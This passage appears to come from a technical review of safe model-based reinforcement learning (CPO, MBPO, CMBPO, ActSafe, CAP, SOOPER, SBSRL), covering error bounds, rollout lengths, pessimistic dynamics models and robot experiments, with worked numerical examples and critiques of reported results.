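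All these quantities are estimated from samples, so an estimate that happens to be too low can allow an unsafe step. Achiam and colleagues therefore add to the cost a learned model's estimate of the probability that the agent will soon enter an unsafe state. In their experiments, this safety margin almost completely made up for the approximation errors.

The CPO experiments used simulated robots that had to run in a circle without leaving a corridor, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept constraint costs close to the limit in every task, while a primal-dual method with the same trust region often over- or under-corrected. Fixed penalties did worse. A four-legged robot trained to run in a circle incurred massive costs with a penalty of 1 and never earned any reward with a penalty of 5.

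Later researchers had more trouble with CPO. In *Embedding Safety into RL*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024) write that it tends to oscillate around the cost limit with high overshoot. They blame noisy cost estimates and a constraint that has no effect until the policy is close to the limit. Their method changes the measure of distance between policies so that it grows to infinity as the cost approaches the limit. An exact trust region would then contain only safe policies. In practice they also have to estimate costs, so they keep a recovery step. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still builds on CPO's update.

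### From Dyna to short rollouts

Training a model-free learner on predicted experience goes back to Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1990. After each real step, a Dyna agent updates its model, then uses it to make many extra updates to its value estimates. *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from 1996, compares Dyna with Q-learning, a standard model-free method, on a maze. Dyna found an optimal policy in 62,000 real steps, 8.6 times fewer than Q-learning's 531,000. But it used 5.8 times as much computation, making about 3.1 million updates compared with Q-learning's 531,000.

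*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) extended this idea with model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which starts rollouts of k steps from recorded states. Dyna is the special case with k = 1. Longer rollouts show the learner more of where its current policy leads, but they also let more errors build up.

If 1% of predicted steps go wrong, a 5-step rollout contains an error 5% of the time and a 200-step rollout 87% of the time. An early error affects every later step, because the model continues from a state that the agent would not have reached. On average, 57% of the predicted states in a 200-step rollout come at or after the first error, compared with 3% when the same 200 steps are split into forty 5-step rollouts. The short rollouts can still cover the whole task because they can start anywhere in a recorded episode.

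Janner and colleagues first derived a bound for full-length rollouts. The true return is at least the return in the model minus

$$\frac{2\gamma r_{\max}(\varepsilon_m+2\varepsilon_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{4r_{\max}\varepsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma},$$

where r_max is the largest reward, ε_m measures the model's error and ε_π measures how far the policy has moved since the agent collected the data. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, a model error of 0.01 and no change in the policy, this penalty is 198. Returns can't exceed 100, so the bound is useless even for a model this accurate.

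A second bound, for k-step rollouts, is tightest when k = 0, which means not using the model at all. Janner and colleagues consider the bound too pessimistic because it does not account for the model's ability to generalise. They kept each model fixed while the policy changed, and measured the model's error on the new policies. The error grew, but more slowly for models trained on more data.

The conclusion changes when the bound uses ε_m′, the model's error under the new policy. Rearranging the bound shows that extending a rollout from k to k + 1 steps improves it as long as ε_m′ is below γ^k ε_π, where ε_π is how far the policy has moved. For example, if γ = 0.99, ε_π = 0.07 and ε_m′ = 0.05, the best length is 34 steps. If ε_m′ is 0.08 instead, the best length is zero. The agent can only estimate ε_m′, so the bound is more useful for choosing a rollout length than for guaranteeing that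 a particular update will help.

Short rollouts are still common. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes implementations that use roughly 5 to 20 predicted transitions for each real one once the model is reliable enough, while the real data limits the effect of model bias.

### How CMBPO decides when to trust its model

Zanger and colleagues extend CPO's bound to predicted data. The true change in cost can exceed the predicted change by at most

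$$\frac{4B}{1-\gamma}\Big[\varepsilon_\pi\varepsilon_m+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\big(\varepsilon_\pi^2+2\varepsilon_\pi\varepsilon_m\big)\Big],$$

where B is the largest amount by which one step can change the estimate of total cost. Every term contains ε_π, so the error disappears if the policy stays the same, however bad the model is.

The bound is also loose. With a policy change of 0.07, a model error of 0.05, B = 1 and γ = 0.97, it allows an error of 52, although the discounted cost can't exceed about 33 when each step costs at most 1. Even with a perfect model, it would allow an error of 21. Zanger and colleagues therefore use the bound only as a guide to what the algorithm should control. They replace the worst-case errors with averages and limit the policy change and the model error separately. These changes make the algorithm practical, but the proof no longer applies to it.

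The agent can't measure the model's true error on new states, so CMBPO uses the disagreement between the networks in its ensemble. This controls two settings:

- The share of real data rises when disagreement rises. Suppose the average disagreement is 1 at first and the agent trains on 40% real data, which sets a limit of 0.6. If disagreement rises to 1.5, the share of real data has to rise to 60%.
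- Each rollout stops when its accumulated disagreement reaches a limit. If the limit allows 5 steps at first and disagreement then halves, rollouts can last about 10 steps.

Both limits depend on the first model, which the agent trains on a small dataset from an untrained policy. If that model is poor, the limits are lax. Disagreement also can't reveal an error that all the networks share. If the robot has never knocked over a wall, they may all make the same wrong prediction of what happens next. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) also modifies MBPO to estimate where the model is reliable and adapt its rollouts to that estimate.

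CMBPO learns to predict states and rewards, but the user supplies the cost function. This avoids the errors of a learned cost function, provided that the user can define unsafe states by a formula. The rollouts use each network's average prediction instead of sampling from its predicted distribution. Zanger and colleagues found this more stable, but it can hide occasional accidents. If a robot's average path just clears a wall, the rollouts may never show the times it would hit the wall.

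### Judging a whole episode from a few steps

A short rollout can't show whether a policy stays within a budget for the whole episode. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) points out that a limit of one violation per three-step plan could allow about 70 violations in a 200-step episode.

CMBPO's rollouts end before the episode does, so it uses a second neural network to estimate the cost still to come after each state. If costs are spread evenly over a long episode and γ = 0.97, 86% of the discounted cost comes after the fifth step, so this estimate matters a great deal. Shorter rollouts reduce the effect of errors in the dynamics model but make the agent more dependent on its cost estimates, which it trains partly on its own earlier estimates.

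Zanger and colleagues saw this problem in an ablation. When they replaced the adaptive rollouts with fixed schedules that grew from 3 to 15 steps or from 5 to 25, the value estimates often deteriorated, sometimes permanently. Combining adaptive rollouts with adaptive mixing improved returns and constraint satisfaction, though the benefit of adaptive mixing on its own was less clear.

Latyshev and colleagues found a related trade-off when planning with a fixed cost threshold. When they counted only the cost of the predicted steps, they needed extremely small thresholds to keep the agent safe, which lowered its reward. They also tried including the estimated later cost, but early in training the estimates were so high that the agent could hardly explore.

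### The 10–20-fold saving

Zanger and colleagues tested CMBPO on three tasks in a physics simulator. In one, a four-legged robot had to run forward without getting too close to walls that could fall over. In another, a two-legged runner had to keep its distance from a moving object. The third was the circle task from the CPO experiments. They compared CMBPO with CPO and with Lagrangian versions of two similar methods, PPO and TRPO.

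The table also shows the total cost, in thousands, that each method incurred in training before it produced a policy that met the constraint and reached a given return.

| Task | Return required | CMBPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot with walls | 2,500 | 18 | 527 | 422 | 385 |
| Two-legged runner | 3,000 | 58 | 100 | 515 | 223 |
| Four-legged robot in a circle | 2,000 | 107 | 2,395 | 1,548 | 1,576 |

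CMBPO had the lowest total cost in every task, mainly because it needed fewer steps. During training, it kept to the cost limit slightly less consistently than the safe baselines. For the two-legged runner, CPO's total cost was only 1.7 times as high as CMBPO's. If CMBPO also used 10 to 20 times fewer steps than CPO in this task, it incurred about 6 to 12 times as much cost per step. Whether a lower total at a higher rate is an improvement depends on the application. Fewer total collisions are better for a robot that trains alone in a padded room, but a high collision rate may be unacceptable if people are nearby.

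The size of the saving is also uncertain. The abstract reports a factor of 10 to 20, while the main text reports one to two orders of magnitude, or 10 to 100 times. The results come from four runs of CMBPO and only two of each baseline. All the baselines are on-policy methods, which normally discard their data after each update, whereas CMBPO keeps old data to train its model and start its rollouts. Some of the saving may therefore come from reusing data. Comparing CMBPO with a model-free method that also reuses data would have better shown how much the model contributes.

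The cost definitions are lenient too. The four-legged robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step too close to a wall and for toppling over, which ends the episode. The limit is 10, so the robot could topple over in every episode and still count as safe, although it would lose reward. If the limit applies to the discounted cost, as in the paper's formulas, it also allows the robot to spend 30% of its time too close to a wall.

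Zanger and colleagues didn't try CMBPO on a physical robot. In preliminary tests on Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with hazards, CMBPO performed poorly, which they attribute to incomplete observations and strong correlations between state variables. They consider this the method's main limitation.

### Lagrangian PPO with a learned model

Jayant and Bhatnagar (2022), in *Model-based Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via a Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithm*, got better results on Safety Gym, using state descriptions that make the dynamics easier to learn. They train Lagrangian PPO on rollouts from an ensemble of learned dynamics models. Most rollouts start at the beginning of an episode and stop early, so their total cost is lower than a full episode's.

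One correction is to reduce the budget in proportion to the rollout's length. If a rollout covers a tenth of the episode and the budget is 18, its share is 1.8. Jayant and Bhatnagar found that this still led to violations, which they attribute to errors in the model. Uneven costs may also contribute. If a robot needs some time to reach the first hazard, the first tenth of the episode contains less than a tenth of the cost. To reduce violations, Jayant and Bhatnagar multiply the budget by a factor β that the user has to tune. A lower β reduces cost, but if it is too low, the agent earns little reward.

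In two tasks, a simulated robot had to reach goals among 15 hazards. With eight runs per method, the model-based version needed 450,000 steps to reach the reward that ordinary Lagrangian PPO reached after about 2 million. Jayant and Bhatnagar report that the model-based version was 3 to 4 times more data-efficient and had about 60% fewer violations in total. By these figures, it had 1.2 to 1.6 times as many violations per step, so here too the lower total came from shorter training. The final policies met the cost limit in both tasks.

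This saving isn't directly comparable with the 10–20-fold one because the tasks and learning methods differ. Latyshev and colleagues also criticise the method for relying on manually generated distance readings, which makes it harder to use on other benchmarks.

### When to refit the model

As the policy changes, the agent reaches states that are rare in its model's training data. Refitting the model too rarely lets the policy exploit the model's old errors, but collecting real data too often reduces the saving. MBPO refits on a regular schedule. Jayant and Bhatnagar instead compare the new policy with the previous one in each network of the ensemble. If the new policy earns more reward in a large enough share of the networks, based on a threshold set by the user, training continues with the same model. Otherwise, the agent collects real data and refits.

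This rule detects when the networks no longer agree that the policy's reward is improving, but it does not check cost. Training can continue with the same model even if every network predicts a rising cost, and only the Lagrange multiplier then discourages the policy from becoming less safe. A safer version could also require most of the networks to predict a cost within the budget. Neither version would detect errors that all the networks share.

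### A newer world model

SPOWL, an algorithm by Latyshev and colleagues, uses a world model, a dynamics model that predicts a compressed internal description of the state. It learns a safe policy and also plans three steps ahead. It uses the planned action only if its value estimates predict at least as much reward and no more cost than the policy's own action. In most tasks, more than 60% of the actions came from planning.

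The table shows results after 5 million steps for SPOWL and other methods, including SafeDreamer, an earlier world-model method. It covers three of the seven tasks, in which a robot has to reach goals while avoiding hazards. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO had a cost limit of 25 per episode, while SPOWL and SafeDreamer aimed for almost no cost.

| Robot | Method | Reward | Cost per episode | Cost per 1,000 training steps |
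|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | SPOWL | 26.9 | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| Point | SafeDreamer | 12.0 | 10.3 | 16.0 |
| Point | PPO-Lagrangian | 14.5 | 19.7 | 36.1 |
| Point | CPO | 19.2 | 31.0 | 27.5 |
| Car | SPOWL | 31.3 | 1.0 | 11.3 |
| Car | SafeDreamer | 6.6 | 0 | 12.7 |
| Car | PPO-Lagrangian | 18.4 | 30.5 | 34.5 |
| Car | CPO | 21.6 | 25.6 | 32.1 |
| Dog | SPOWL | 19.0 | 0.3 | 28.6 |
| Dog | SafeDreamer | 1.1 | 0 | 26.0 |
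| Dog | PPO-Lagrangian | 0 | 21.8 | 37.6 |
| Dog | CPO | 0 | 0 | 22.4 |

SPOWL earned the most reward in all three tasks, with very low final costs. The dog shows why safety figures need to appear alongside reward. CPO had no final cost and the lowest cost during training, but its robot never learned the task. (Latyshev and colleagues write that model-free methods learned it successfully, which contradicts the zeros in their table.)

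SPOWL's final safety is also weak evidence of its safety during training. The car's final policy had a cost of 1 per episode, but training averaged 11.3 per 1,000 steps, for a total of about 56,500. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge the early violations and say that reducing them is their next goal.

### What the savings leave out

The 1996 survey measures data efficiency by the number of steps needed to reach a given result, while Latyshev and colleagues compare results after a given number of steps. The second measure can make a slow learner look incapable when it only needs more steps. Jayant and Bhatnagar report that ordinary Lagrangian PPO converged after around 2 million steps in their tasks, but robots that are harder to control may need far more than 5 million.

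Total cost has a similar problem because it includes cost that the budget allows. With a budget of 10, a policy that costs 9 per episode accumulates 9,000 over 1,000 episodes without ever exceeding its limit. Milosevic and colleagues use "cost regret", which sums only the amounts above the budget across all training updates. This measures violations better, and amounts below the budget don't cancel out amounts above it.

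None of these measures includes computation. Zanger and colleagues give no computing times, although CMBPO trains seven networks in addition to the policy and value estimates. Latyshev and colleagues say that SPOWL needs more computation than model-free methods, even with an efficient implementation. The extra computation is usually worthwhile if each real step adds wear to a robot, but not if the "real" environment is a fast simulator.

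Tuning can also use up the data saved. Zanger and colleagues chose a different initial share of real data for each task (40%, 30% and 20%) and longer initial rollouts for the circle task. If an engineer has to try ten combinations on the real robot, a tenfold saving disappears. Tuning in a simulator avoids this, but the settings that work best in simulation may not suit the real robot.

Early training is especially risky because the agent has to gather data before it has a useful model. Jayant and Bhatnagar note that a cautious agent explores less, so its data cover fewer situations and its model may be worse. They noticed this most with the dog robot. A known safe policy could collect the first data, but the model would still be unreliable in the dangerous states that this policy avoids.

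A method that learns quickly may also stop improving sooner, but Janner and colleagues report that MBPO matched the final performance of the best model-free methods. CMBPO matched or exceeded its baselines on its three tasks, though Zanger and colleagues suspect that some of its advantage came from exploring while it was temporarily over the constraint limit. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024) points to limitations of Dyna-style methods in broader settings and calls for more diverse benchmarks. CMBPO's poor results on Safety Gym illustrate why these are needed.

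### Expected improvement and tested safety

The bounds for CPO, MBPO and CMBPO give a worst case for the expected return or cost if the size of the policy change, the model's error and the largest advantage are known. With neural networks, the agent can only estimate these three quantities from the states it has visited, and the worst state may be one it has never seen. A small predicted change in cost is therefore a reason to expect a safe update, but the bounds include no failure probability, so they can't guarantee safety with, say, 95% probability.

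A safety test on held-out real data can give such a guarantee even if the model's accuracy is unknown, as long as the test's statistical assumptions hold. Adding one to CMBPO would make its claim much stronger but would require more real data. In the cart-pole example, one candidate needed 610 episodes to pass the test. At 200 steps per episode, that is 122,000 steps, so the 450,000 steps in Jayant and Bhatnagar's entire training run would be enough for fewer than four such tests.

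An engineer could use less real-world data by making many updates in the model and testing only the last policy before it goes onto the robot. But that policy may differ greatly from the one that collected the data, which would make importance sampling unreliable. Testing the policy directly on the robot would avoid this problem, but someone would have to supervise it because the policy might be unsafe.

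## Exploring with pessimistic models: from Gaussian processes to robots

CMBPO uses the disagreement between its networks to decide how long a predicted rollout can last, but not to decide whether a policy is safe enough to run. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) uses model uncertainty to make that safety decision. Its agent calculates the highest cost a policy could have under any dynamics consistent with the data, and runs the policy only if this cost is within the budget. OptPess-LP applies the same pessimism to small tables of states, and ActSafe extends it to continuous states and actions, where the agent has to predict the effects of actions it has never tried.

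### Predictions with an error band

In ActSafe's theory, the dynamics model is a Gaussian process, which predicts the value of an unknown function and attaches a standard deviation to each prediction. The user chooses a kernel k(x, x′), which expresses how similar the function's values should be at two inputs. Here an input x is a state together with an action, and a separate Gaussian process predicts each variable of the next state. Given the recorded outcomes y, the prediction and its variance are

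$$\mu_n(x)=k_n(x)^{\top}(K_n+\nu^2 I)^{-1}y,\qquad \sigma_n^2(x)=k(x,x)-k_n(x)^{\top}(K_n+\nu^2 I)^{-1}k_n(x).$$

The vector k_n(x) holds the similarity of x to each recorded input, the matrix K_n holds the similarities among the recorded inputs, and ν² is the variance of the noise. Suppose the agent has one record, with an outcome of 0.5, a noise variance of 0.04 and k(x, x) = 1:

| Similarity to the recorded input | Prediction | Standard deviation |
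|---|---|---|
| 1 (the same input) | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

A Gaussian process's kernel lets one observation reduce uncertainty about similar actions, so the agent can learn something about a risky action by trying a milder one. With a tabular model, it would have to learn about each state-action pair separately. The model's predictive variance depends only on the inputs, not the outcomes, so the agent can estimate how informative a trajectory will be before running it.

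A safety guarantee also requires the model to be calibrated. This means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics lie within β_n σ_n(x) of the prediction at every input and in every episode. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the multiplier as

$$\beta_n=B+\sqrt{2\Big(\Gamma_n+1+\ln\frac{m}{\delta}\Big)},$$

where m is the number of state variables. B limits how complicated the dynamics can be, measured by a norm that depends on the kernel. Γ_n is the maximum information gain, the most that the data collected so far could have reduced the model's uncertainty. With B = 1, Γ_n = 10, m = 2 and δ = 0.05, the multiplier is 6.4. An ordinary 95% interval for a single prediction uses 1.96, but this band has to hold everywhere at once.

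The user has to know B in advance, and if B is too low, the band may not contain the true dynamics. This is a concern for robots because their motion changes abruptly when a foot hits the ground or a wheel hits a kerb.

### How the safe set grows

Let V_C(π, f) be the expected cost of policy π if the dynamics were f, and let M_n be the set of all dynamics that have stayed inside the error bands so far. The pessimistic cost of a policy is

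$$P_n(\pi)=\max_{f\in M_n}V_C(\pi,f).$$

ActSafe starts from a set of policies that the user knows to be safe. After each episode, it adds a policy π if some policy π′ already in the set satisfies P_n(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d. The distance D limits how much more π could cost than π′. With Δ_t for the difference between their actions at step t, it is

$$D(\pi,\pi')=\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\min\{L_C\Delta_t,\,2C_{\max}\}+T\,C_{\max}\min\{L_f\Delta_t/\nu,\,1\}\Big],$$

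where T is the number of steps, C_max is the largest cost of a step, and L_C and L_f limit how fast the cost and the dynamics can change. This rule is very strict. With 100 steps, C_max, L_C and L_f all equal to 1 and ν = 0.1, a policy whose pessimistic cost is one unit below the budget can only vouch for policies whose actions differ from its own by about 0.00001.

As and colleagues acknowledge that this rule is difficult to evaluate with continuous actions. Their practical version accepts any policy whose own pessimistic cost is within the budget. They describe the resulting set as a subset of the original one, but this isn't always true, because a policy can have a low pessimistic cost without being close to any policy already in the set. The practical rule is still safe if the model is calibrated, because the true dynamics are then among the dynamics it checks. However, a known safe policy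 can fail this check while the model is still very uncertain, so the agent may initially have no policy it can run.

For a fixed number of episodes, the agent first ignores the reward and runs the safe policy that should pass through the most uncertain states and actions. It is optimistic about this objective, assuming whichever plausible dynamics would make the episode most informative. The new data narrow the error bands, which lowers the pessimistic costs and lets more policies into the safe set. The agent then maximises reward within that set.

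An agent that seeks only reward might never enlarge the safe set enough. For example, a delivery robot may earn no reward for practising gentle braking, but it can't establish that a faster route is safe until it knows how its brakes respond.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem has five assumptions:

- The agent starts with at least one policy that meets the budget.
- The dynamics and the cost change at most in proportion to changes in the state and action, and all policies are continuous.
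- The noise at each step is independent and normally distributed, with the same variance throughout.
- The dynamics have a norm of at most B under a bounded kernel. This is what makes the Gaussian process calibrated.
- The reward and cost functions are known and bounded.

Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that ActSafe runs has an expected cost within the budget. As in OptPess-LP, δ covers the whole run. The guarantee doesn't limit the probability of an unsafe episode.

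The second part of the theorem concerns reward. The final policy earns within ε of the best policy that the agent could reach by expanding the safe set H times, once the number of exploratory episodes n satisfies

$$\frac{n}{\Gamma_n\beta_n^4}\;\ge\;\frac{(H+1)\,T^6C^4}{\varepsilon^2}\cdot\frac{m\,\sigma_0^2}{\ln(1+\sigma_0^2/\nu^2)}.$$

Here σ₀ is the initial standard deviation, and C is 1 + √m times the largest of C_max, the maximum reward per step and σ₀. Doubling the episode length multiplies the required number of episodes by at least 64. Suppose there are two state variables, ten steps and one expansion, with ν = 0.1, ε = 1 and σ₀, C_max and the maximum reward all equal to 1. If Γ_n is 10 and β_n is 6.4, the formula requires about 500 billion episodes. The proof divides C by the noise level, but the theorem's statement omits this division, and including it multiplies the number by 10,000.

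The safety guarantee holds from the first episode, so it doesn't depend on this enormous number. However, the reward guarantee covers only policies that the agent can reach through a chain of safe ones. If the agent can reach the best policy only through unsafe ones, it may never find it.

As and colleagues tested the Gaussian-process version of ActSafe on two simulated tasks in which the agent must swing a pole upright. One had a fixed pivot and a limit on the pole's speed, and the other had the pole on a cart and a limit on the cart's position. ActSafe incurred no cost in ten episodes of exploration. A version that relied on the average prediction did incur costs, as did OPAX, an exploration method without safety constraints. ActSafe also earned less reward than both, which As and colleagues attribute to its pessimism.

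This version doesn't fully match the theorem either. It replaces the constraint with a large penalty, and it uses the highest cost among a limited number of sampled trajectories as the worst plausible cost. In the task with the fixed pivot, the budget was zero, which no policy could have met exactly because normally distributed noise gives every policy some chance of breaking the speed limit.

### From Gaussian processes to camera images

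Gaussian processes are hard to scale to camera images and large datasets. For these, As and colleagues use an ensemble of neural networks as a world model. This replaces most of what the proof relies on:

| In the theorem | In the image version |
|---|---|
| Calibrated error band | Disagreement between networks, with no proof of calibration |
| Worst cost over all plausible dynamics | Predicted cost plus λ times the disagreement, with λ set by hand |
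| Known safe policies at the start | 200,000 steps of data collection without a penalty for unsafe behaviour |
| Direct observation of the state | A state that the networks infer from images |
| Exact solution of the constrained problem | A log-barrier optimiser, whose assumption of unbiased estimates As and colleagues can't formally satisfy |

The log barrier makes the objective much worse as the pessimistic cost approaches the budget, which keeps updates away from the limit. When As and colleagues replaced the barrier with a Lagrangian method, the agent earned slightly more reward but did not stay within the budget throughout training.

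The main experiments used Safety Gym, with a cost budget of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. In three tasks with a simple simulated robot, ActSafe violated the constraint far less than CPO and two model-based methods, but earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA, one of the model-based methods. In three harder versions with few intermediate rewards, ActSafe violated the constraint once and did much better than an agent that pursued only the reward. As and colleagues estimated each policy's cost from 50 episodes, so single episodes could exceed 25 without counting as a violation. The claim of safe learning also doesn't cover harm during the 200-episode warm-up.

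Safety can also make exploration faster. In a cart-pole task with sparse rewards, ActSafe learned the dynamics well enough in 1 million steps, while OPAX needed 1.25 million because it also explored unsafe states irrelevant to the task.

A simulator can replace the warm-up. As and colleagues trained an agent for 300,000 steps in one simulator and then moved it to another with different motor or friction settings. Without both pessimism and the log barrier, the agent did not always stay within the budget after the change. Pessimism sometimes lowered the reward. A more accurate simulator would require less pessimism, so it would help performance as well as safety.

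### Adding uncertainty to the predicted cost

*Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduces CAP, which uses a single model and raises the cost wherever that model is uncertain, instead of searching for the worst plausible dynamics. ActSafe's image version uses a similar penalty.

The argument for feasibility starts with a single step. If the model's prediction of the next state is wrong, the expected future cost is wrong by at most v·u(s, a), where v is the highest possible expected future cost and u(s, a) limits the model's error. Adding up these errors along the model's own trajectories gives

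$$V_C(\pi)\;\le\;\hat{\mathbb{E}}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(C(s_t,a_t)+\gamma v\,u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big],$$

where the expectation on the right is over rollouts in the model. The agent can therefore calculate the whole bound without running the policy. If the raised cost is within the budget in the model, the true cost must be within the budget too.

For a finite problem with S states and A actions, Ma and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following penalty is large enough in all K rounds of training:

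$$u(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{S}{8\,n(s,a)}\ln\frac{4KSA}{\delta}}.$$

Here n(s, a) is the number of times the pair occurs in the data. The guarantee covers every policy that the linear program returns, but not the random policy that collects the first data. Nothing here corresponds to ActSafe's known safe policies.

The penalty is also too large to use. In an 8 × 8 grid with four actions, 30 rounds and δ = 0.05, u is still 1.3 after 59 visits to a state-action pair. With γ = 0.99, this adds about 133 to the cost of a single step, which is otherwise at most 1. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the linear program may then have no solution.

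Even a much smaller penalty can reduce reward. In the two-action example, adding 0.03 to the cost of both actions lowers the probability of playing fast from 20% to 8% and the expected reward from 5.2 to 4.48. Adding more than 0.05 leaves no feasible policy, even though always playing slow is safe.

### Tuning the penalty from observed cost

In practice, CAP sets u to κ/√n(s, a) and adjusts κ after each round:

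$$\kappa\leftarrow\max\{0,\;\kappa+\alpha\,(\text{observed cost}-d)\}.$$

The penalty rises only after the agent exceeds the budget and falls while the agent stays below it, much like the multiplier in a primal-dual method. This avoids needless caution but gives up the guarantee. In the grid example, the proof requires κ to be about 10, whereas the largest fixed value that Ma and colleagues tried was 0.1.

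On 100 random 8 × 8 grids, the adaptive version came close to the optimal reward with no violations in 30 rounds. With κ fixed at zero, the agent also approached the optimum but had the most violations. Fixed positive values of κ led to violations on some grids and made the agent too cautious on others.

For larger problems, CAP takes its penalty from neural networks and plans by sampling action sequences. Ma and colleagues tested it on a simulated two-legged runner with a speed limit and on a racing game played from images, where any skid counted as a violation. They compared it with two model-free methods, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS. All episodes lasted 1,000 steps, so the last column follows from the number of training steps.

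| Task and cost limit | Method | Training steps | Return | Final cost | Unsafe episodes | Share of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner, 152 | CAP | 100,000 | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 | 2% |
| Runner, 152 | PPO-Lagrangian | 1 million | 1,437 | 151 | 108 | 11% |
| Runner, 152 | FOCOPS | 1 million | 1,591 | 160 | 203 | 20% |
| Racing, 0 | CAP | 200,000 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93 | 47% |
| Racing, 0 | PPO-Lagrangian | 1 million | −3.2 | 0 | 101 | 10% |
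| Racing, 0 | FOCOPS | 1 million | 23.4 | 0.8 | 581 | 58% |

CAP did very well on the runner. It learned with a tenth of the data, and its violation rate per episode was much lower, unlike in some of the model-based comparisons in the previous section. The racing result is weaker, because nearly half of CAP's training episodes contained a skid. PPO-Lagrangian had all its violations in the first 200 episodes, and its negative return suggests it then avoided skidding by hardly driving.

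Ma and colleagues also tried fixed penalties in both tasks. With κ = 10, the agent often failed to learn anything useful, while values of 0 and 0.1 led to many violations. The adaptive rule has a limitation in the racing task, where the cost limit is zero. The observed cost can never be below that limit, so κ can never decrease, and the agent can become less cautious only if its model becomes more certain.

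### Three approaches from 2026

Later work applies some of these ideas to physical robots. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent explore until it has to hand control back to an existing conservative policy. Vignola and colleagues test each policy in many sampled versions of the dynamics. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) instead restricts each policy update and doesn't learn a dynamics model.

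| | Wendl and colleagues | Vignola and colleagues | Mestres and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the theorem limits | Expected discounted cost | Expected cost | Expected cost or the probability of an unsafe episode, up to an error margin |
| When the limit applies | Every episode | Every episode | Every policy during K updates |
| Probability that it holds | At least 1 − δ | At least 1 − 2δ | At least 1 − Kδ |
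| Learned dynamics model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardware | Race car | Race car | Humanoid and small drone |
| Where the robot's policy improves | On the car | On the car | In simulation |

### Falling back on a conservative policy

Wendl and colleagues call their algorithm SOOPER. It needs a prior policy that is safe but may perform poorly, which can come from a simulator or from recorded data. At each step of an episode, the agent proposes an action and checks whether

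$$c_{<t}+\gamma^t\,\bar Q_C(s_t,a_t)<d.$$

Here c₍<t₎ is the discounted cost so far, and Q̄_C is a pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost if the agent takes this action and then follows the prior policy. If the check fails, the prior policy chooses the action. Suppose the budget is 10, the agent has incurred a discounted cost of 6, and γ^t is 0.8. An action with an estimated remaining cost of 4 passes, because the total is 6 + 0.8 × 4 = 9.2. An action with an estimate of 6 would bring the total to 10.8, so the prior policy takes over.

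The learner trains in a dynamics model where the episode ends as soon as this check fails, with a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the prior policy would earn from then on. This reward gives the learner a reason to avoid the fallback when it can safely do better. The training problem no longer has an explicit constraint, so standard reinforcement learning methods can solve it.

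SOOPER also adds a bonus for uncertain states and actions to the ordinary reward, so it doesn't need ActSafe's separate exploration stage. Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER's cumulative regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes if the information gain grows slowly enough. ActSafe's theorem covers only the reward of the final policy and doesn't rule out very poor performance during exploration.

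The theorem's assumptions about noise and smooth dynamics resemble ActSafe's, but it requires more of the prior policy. The prior policy must meet the budget under all initially plausible dynamics, and its expected cost must be no higher than the optimal policy's from every state. The second condition could be hard to guarantee in states that the prior policy would normally avoid, which exploration may lead the agent to visit.

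In simulation, Wendl and colleagues trained prior policies under altered dynamics, then continued learning under the true dynamics. SOOPER stayed within the cost budget in all five tasks, and no other method that stayed within it performed clearly better. They also tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, with 60 control decisions per second. Over five runs, it roughly doubled the prior policy's reward and kept the measured cost within its limit throughout training. The practical version uses an ensemble of neural networks, so this result supports the method but does not confirm the theorem's assumptions.

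### Checking a policy in many sampled models

The theorems for ActSafe and similar methods require the worst cost over all plausible dynamics, but their programs use a heuristic instead. Vignola and colleagues address this gap with an algorithm called SBSRL. It draws M complete sets of dynamics from a Gaussian process at the start, then adjusts each sample to stay inside the error bands as data arrive. A policy may run only if its cost is within a slightly reduced budget in every sample.

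The proof works if at least one sample is within a distance ζ of the true dynamics everywhere. The agent doesn't need to know which sample this is, because the policy has to be safe in all of them. The reduction in the budget covers the remaining difference:

$$\text{reduction}=\frac{\zeta\sqrt m\,T^2C_{\max}}{\nu}.$$

With two state variables, 100 steps, C_max = 1 and ν = 0.1, a reduction of one unit requires a sample within 0.000007 of the truth. Finding one that close can take a huge number of samples. If a randomly drawn function has a 0.7% chance of staying within ζ of zero, and B = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 179,000 samples for two state variables and 11 billion for four. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer were enough in practice, but the proof doesn't cover those smaller numbers.

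To explore, SBSRL requires each episode to pass through a minimum amount of uncertainty, rather than adding a bonus to the reward. If the policy with the highest predicted reward already meets this minimum, the agent runs it. When no safe policy can meet it, the agent has learned enough about the dynamics and stops exploring. The theorem then guarantees a nearly optimal reward among the policies reachable from the starting set along a continuous path of safe policies.

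The Gaussian-process version met the safety constraint in every round of the two pole-swinging tasks, while a version that checked only the average prediction did not. In the task with the fixed pivot, SBSRL also found a good policy sooner than ActSafe, whether ActSafe used three or five episodes of pure exploration.

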